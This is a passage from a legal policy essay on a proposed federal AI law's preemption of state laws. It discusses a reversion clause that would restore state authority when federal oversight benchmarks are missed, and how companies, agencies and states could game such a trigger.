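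Section 3(f)(4) of the FRONTIER Act is a model for this. If the Under Secretary raised the size thresholds, the section would delay the change for at least 180 days and apply it only to obligations arising afterward. That delay would be too long for state laws, because it would leave a neglected subject without effective supervision for another six months. Thirty days would be enough for a report that a company could write in a week.

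The return of preemption raises the opposite problem. If a developer broke a valid state law in 2030 and preemption resumed in 2032, section 9's ban on enforcement could stop the state from finishing its case. In *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the new Civil Rights Act ended state trespass prosecutions over earlier lunch-counter sit-ins. A developer sued by a state could delay the case until preemption resumed, then use the same reasoning to seek dismissal.

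### While the trigger is in dispute

If the inspector general reported a missed benchmark and a developer sued, nobody would know for months whether federal or state law applied. A developer that ignored state law would risk daily penalties if it lost. If it complied and then won, it could not recover its compliance costs, because states are generally immune from suits for damages. Judges also usually treat blocking a state's law as a serious harm to the state in itself.

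Without instructions from Congress, each court would weigh those harms for itself, and courts could reach different answers. The Supreme Court made this more likely in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which held that federal judges generally cannot issue injunctions that protect people who did not sue. OpenAI could win relief from SB 53 while Google still had to comply. California's constitution also forbids state agencies to stop enforcing a statute on preemption grounds until an appellate court has ruled that it is preempted, so the Office of Emergency Services might have to keep demanding reports even if its lawyers thought federal law preempted SB 53.

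The FRONTIER Act's rules on emergency orders to halt a dangerous model offer a better arrangement. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review an order. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, and the order would stay in force during the review unless the judge decided otherwise. A developer could not contest the validity of a final order again when the government sued to enforce it. Congress has to state that last rule in the statute, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that judges in enforcement cases are otherwise free to disagree with an agency's reading of the law.

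Having one court in Washington hear challenges would give every state and developer the same answer, though state officials would dislike having to go there to learn whether their own laws are in force. The inspector general's finding should stay in effect while the case continues. Leaving a wrong finding in place would lead developers to send some unnecessary reports to state offices, but suspending a correct one could mean that nobody reads a report about stolen model weights. The harms are more evenly balanced for public disclosure, because a company cannot take back a published safety framework, so developers should be able to file such documents under seal until the court rules.

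### Wording that avoids these problems

These additions to the model clause are illustrative too. Subsection (f) would replace section 9(b)'s ban on adopting or enforcing state laws.

> *Illustrative additions to section 9A*
>
> (f) *Immunity.* While section 9 applies to a subject, no developer is liable under a state law that section 9 covers. A state may pass such a law at any time, to take effect when section 9 does not apply.
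>
> (g) *Earlier laws.* When section 9 stops applying to a subject, a state may enforce any unrepealed law on that subject without reenacting it.
>
> (h) *Conduct.* No state may penalize a developer for conduct that occurred while section 9 applied. A state may require a developer to report, within 30 days after a lapse, any incident from the previous 90 days that the developer has not reported to a federal office. If section 9 applies again, a state may finish any case about conduct during the lapse.
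>
> (i) *Review.* Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., may decide whether officials met a benchmark. A state or developer must sue within 60 days after the Inspector General publishes a result or, if there is none, after March 1. The court shall interpret the benchmarks for itself and rule within 120 days.
>
> (j) *Pending cases.* The Inspector General's result stands until the court sets it aside. If there is no result, the benchmark counts as missed until the court sets that outcome aside. Until the court rules, developers may file state disclosures under seal, and no state penalty accrues against a developer that does so.
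>
> (k) *Invalidity.* If a court holds that a missed benchmark cannot end preemption, section 9 has no effect.

Subsection (k) may matter most. When a court strikes down part of a statute, it asks whether Congress would have enacted the rest alone. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court struck down the whole betting law. In *Chadha*, it removed only the veto, so the Attorney General kept the power that the veto was supposed to check. If a court likewise removed only the reversion clause, developers would have permanent preemption with no conditions. Under subsection (k), they would lose preemption along with the clause, so they would have little reason to challenge it.

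## How companies, agencies and states could game a trigger

A developer that decided not to fight a reversion clause in court could still try to ensure that federal officials met a benchmark, at least on paper, since most developers would want the national rule to last. Federal officials would usually want to meet the benchmark too, though a few might prefer to fail. States that wanted their power back would gain from a missed benchmark whether or not the federal office deserved to fail.

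### What companies already spend

Developers have plenty of money to influence how Congress writes the benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to disclosure filings reviewed in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so the amount spent on preemption is unknown.

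Election spending is easier to tie to the issue. Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, disagree about AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races at $79 million for the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure, over $180 million, because it counts donations to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, including money not yet spent.

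The most expensive contest was a June primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks then grew cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

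Public First's spending on Bores contradicts an AI regulation advocate's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a super PAC can't run a television advertisement about whether an office should have 30 or 60 days to review a report, so lobbyists would probably settle such details with little public attention. OSHA's staffing benchmark for California fell by three-quarters after the agency let the states help recalculate it. Congress could prevent this by putting the numbers in the statute, as the model clause does. However, the numbers would go out of date, and only Congress could change them. Congress would have less reason to act once preemption was in place, as Bullock has argued about early preemption generally.

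### What companies could do after enactment

The FRONTIER Act would reward developers for delaying federal rules in court. The duty to retain an IVO begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one, so a developer that persuaded a judge to block the licensing rules would postpone its own duty. Meanwhile, section 9 would keep states from requiring audits.

The truck makers in *Myrick* tried something similar when they claimed protection under a brake standard that their industry had persuaded a court to suspend. They lost because the standard was no longer in effect.

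The model clause starts preemption only when the federal replacement is ready, which removes most of the reward for gaming the trigger. But if a court suspended the framework rules after preemption began, state disclosure law would remain preempted. Adding the words "while the rules are in effect" would close this gap. If one company's lawsuit then got the rules suspended, state disclosure law would return for every developer, even if the suit was a justified challenge to a badly written rule.

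Easy cases can inflate a benchmark that uses percentages. Suppose the office receives ten difficult reports in a year, all about stolen model weights, and reviews only five of them on time. If developers also sent in 40 reports of trivial breaches, which the staff could clear in a day or two, the on-time rate would rise from 50 percent to 90 percent. The bill bans misleading statements in a developer's public reports on its models, but not in its incident reports.

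*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same arithmetic in politics. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in the midterms. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Padding could not hide a late review of a report about harm or loss of control, because the model clause requires the office to review all such reports on time. Congress could drop the percentage and extend that requirement to the other two kinds of critical incident, stolen weights and models that deceive their developers. The office would then miss its benchmark if it reviewed even one report of a minor breach late, and would need the cure period more often.

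Developers could also shop for a lenient IVO. Bullock warned that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees will compete to cause them "the least hassle and difficulty". He was writing about the Illinois law, but the FRONTIER Act's annual audit has nearly the same loose wording about accepted practices and "demonstrated competence". The bill is stricter with IVOs. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for them and must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem. But that penalty comes only after the model is found to be unacceptably risky, and a lenient IVO would count the same as a strict one under the model clause's audit benchmark.

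A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to fix this. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Economists including Esther Duflo randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

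The Under Secretary could assign IVOs in the same way. The bill already allows the rechecking, since the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. Random assignment would be harder because it needs several IVOs able to take on clients, and there may be only one at first. Developers would also object to showing their most sensitive material to an organization they did not choose.

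The last method is to stay small on paper. France places extra duties on companies with 50 employees, and economists have long found an unusual number of French companies with 49. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by counting the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, and the computing used to fine-tune a model after its first training run. But it leaves three openings:

- The definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that a parent company owns directly.
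- A large frontier developer must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would need neither a safety framework nor an audit.
- A company could train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one and release only the smaller. The bill's emergency orders reach models made this way, but its computing threshold does not count the larger model's training.

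Congress could fix the definitions one by one, but a more general remedy would be to exempt a developer from state law only where it has the matching federal duty. A company that avoided the federal category would then fall under state law, so it would gain little. The drawback is that genuine startups would lose their protection from a patchwork of state laws. That matters little while state laws also use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a state could set a lower one.

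### What padding is worth

How much a developer would spend on gaming the trigger depends on how much it would lose in a lapse. The figures below are invented. Suppose a lapse would cost one developer $40 million in extra compliance with state law, divided among the three subjects of section 9. Suppose also that only one benchmark is in danger.

| Benchmark in danger | Cost of state law on that subject | Most it is worth spending under an all-or-nothing trigger | Most it is worth spending under reversion by subject |
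|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $2 million | $40 million | $2 million |
| Disclosure | $8 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| Audits and assessments | $30 million | $40 million | $30 million |

If each of the 40 trivial reports cost $100,000 in staff and lawyers' time, padding the incident benchmark would cost the developer $4 million. Padding would save it $40 million under an all-or-nothing trigger but only $2 million under reversion by subject, where it would do better to let the office miss the benchmark.

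This advantage is smaller than it looks. Ten developers in the same position could split the cost through a trade association, each paying $400,000 to save $2 million. Reversion by subject also does little to reduce the incentive to game audits, which account for most of the money at stake. A developer would spend up to $30 million to keep a lenient IVO in business, compared with $40 million under the other trigger. If all three benchmarks were in danger of being missed at once, a developer would have $40 million at stake under either trigger.

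A larger stake also gives developers more reason to want a competent federal office. The think tank IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000, so the $4 million would pay for 11 reviewers, who could clear the difficult reports honestly. Developers cannot give the office the money directly, and the bill's fees cover only the cost of the registry. Congress could extend the fees to incident reviews, which would make paying for reviewers a realistic alternative to padding. The office would then depend on the companies it regulates, as the OCC did when large banks were choosing between state and federal charters.

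### What agencies could do

The Under Secretary could meet the 180-day deadline with a rule that adds nothing to the statute. The bill requires the framework rules to "address" each item that a safety framework must cover, and a rule that merely copied the list would arguably do so. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court gave no special weight to the Attorney General's reading of a regulation that did little more than paraphrase its statute. Companies can also comply with documents that have little substance. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms.

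Congress could prevent this by requiring the rules to set a measurable requirement for each item, such as how long before release a developer must finish testing for dangerous capabilities. The Under Secretary would then have to choose numbers within six months, while testing methods were still changing, and a badly chosen number could be worse than having no number.

Officials who judge whether their own programs meet a condition tend to find that they do. In 1981 Congress made military aid to El Salvador depend on the President certifying every six months that its government was making progress on human rights. President Reagan issued the first certificate in January 1982, the day after American newspapers reported that Salvadoran soldiers had killed hundreds of villagers around El Mozote. He continued to certify progress through 1983. The model clause instead has the Inspector General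 do the count and treats a missing result as a failure. The Inspector General would need staff who could tell whether an incident report had been properly reviewed or merely signed, and would have to compete with the Under Secretary and the developers to hire them.

An administration could also fail on purpose. A reversion clause has the advantage of giving one that dislikes AI regulation little reason to do so, since failure would bring back state laws it dislikes even more. When the CFPB's new leaders ordered staff to stop nearly all work in 2025, the order did not bring any of the national rules they disliked under stricter state control.

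An administration that prefers strict state laws could end the national rule without asking Congress by leaving incident reports unread. Congress could let developers sue to force an overdue review, but that would increase litigation, and judges might still refuse to put one report ahead of other work. The administration could also deliberately miss a benchmark in a way no court would correct, such as by dismissing every notice of a violation late.

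### What states could do

A state could pass a very strict law that would take effect only if preemption lapsed. Thirteen states had passed abortion bans with a similar trigger before the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Legislators who vote for such a law get credit immediately and may never face the consequences, so they have little reason to work out whether companies could comply. Developers would still have to plan for the law.

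Congress could preempt any dormant state AI law that the state's legislature had not passed or renewed in the previous three years. This would remove forgotten laws, but it would also give lobbyists a chance to block each law's renewal every few years. A few state legislatures meet only every other year, so they would have little time to renew their laws.

Strict dormant laws might be rarer than developers fear. In 2026 a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, died in the Utah Senate after a letter from the Trump administration (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). No federal statute preempted his bill. Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator. Super PACs on both sides are also spending on state elections (Chenoweth, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

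A state that did not want to wait could relabel a rule on developers as a rule on users. For example, it could forbid businesses to use any model whose developer had not published its test results. California had banned both the way slaughterhouses handled certain animals and the sale of the meat. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, so federal law preempted it too. Bullock expects courts to judge relabeled AI rules by their effect, as the justices did in that case.

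Congress could write that approach into section 9, but it would also cover laws with an honest purpose. For example, a state might let electric utilities use only models with published cyberattack tests in order to protect its power grid, and in practice that law would force developers to disclose those tests.

States could also try to trip the trigger. Under the model clause, the Attorney General must answer every notice of a violation from a state attorney general within 180 days, so a state could send 400 notices and wait for one to go unanswered. In 2010 an environmental group asked the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect 404 species in one petition, when the agency was already behind on earlier requests. The next year the agency settled lawsuits over its delays by promising decisions on hundreds of species. In 2016 it limited each petition to a single species.

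A similar limit would help here. Each notice could cover one violation by one developer and include evidence, and the Attorney General could answer duplicates together. Federal lawyers would then be tempted to reject inconvenient notices as incomplete, and a court would have to decide whether they were.

### A rule that can switch off

Even if nobody cheated, companies could object that a national rule that can lapse gives them neither certainty nor a single standard. Representative Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the model clause, a developer would pay for federal audits and reports, watch fifty legislatures in case preemption lapsed, and learn each March whether it had ninety days to prepare for state law. It could comply fully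 and still lose the national rule because an official had not read someone else's report. Companies might reasonably refuse to support such a law, and the country might then have no federal law.

This objection is strongest against a broad ceiling. Section 9 covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports, and a developer can write another report without retraining its model. If a ceiling also covered training and release, as the June draft would have, a lapse during a long training run could be very expensive.

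Companies should also compare the clause with what else Congress might offer. The June draft's three-year sunset would have ended the national rule even if the agency had performed well, while a reversion clause could keep the rule in place for decades if the agency did its job. But a sunset is easier for a developer to plan for, because the developer knows the date in advance and can't know when the Commerce Department might fail.

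One reply is for Congress to delay the return of state law for a year after a missed benchmark, so that companies have time to prepare. This would give them more certainty, but they would still face many standards once the year ended, and the agency's neglect would last a year longer. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules in the meantime, so a year would be tolerable for audits and disclosure but too long if nobody was reading incident reports.

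Another reply is that preemption would revert to a floor, with federal requirements remaining as a minimum. Developers' work to meet those requirements would not be wasted, and the public would keep some protection even in states with no AI law. These are good reasons to write the clause that way, as the model clause does, but they do not answer the objection, because all fifty states could still add their own stricter rules.

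The best reply is a single fallback standard. If preemption lapses, Congress could let states enforce only a law identical to one designated text. The Clean Air Act similarly lets other states adopt California's emission standards but not write their own. Congress would not be ordering any state to pass a law, which *Murphy* forbids, because a state could choose not to legislate. Developers could read the fallback on the day the federal law passed and would never face more than two standards, which they could often satisfy with a single report.

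Requiring states to use one fallback text answers most of the objection but leaves them much less freedom. If the text is one state's current law, that state's legislature could rewrite the rule for the whole country during a lapse. If Congress freezes the text, it may be out of date by the time anyone needs it. Either way, states would regain the right to regulate, but most could only copy the fallback and could not try something new.
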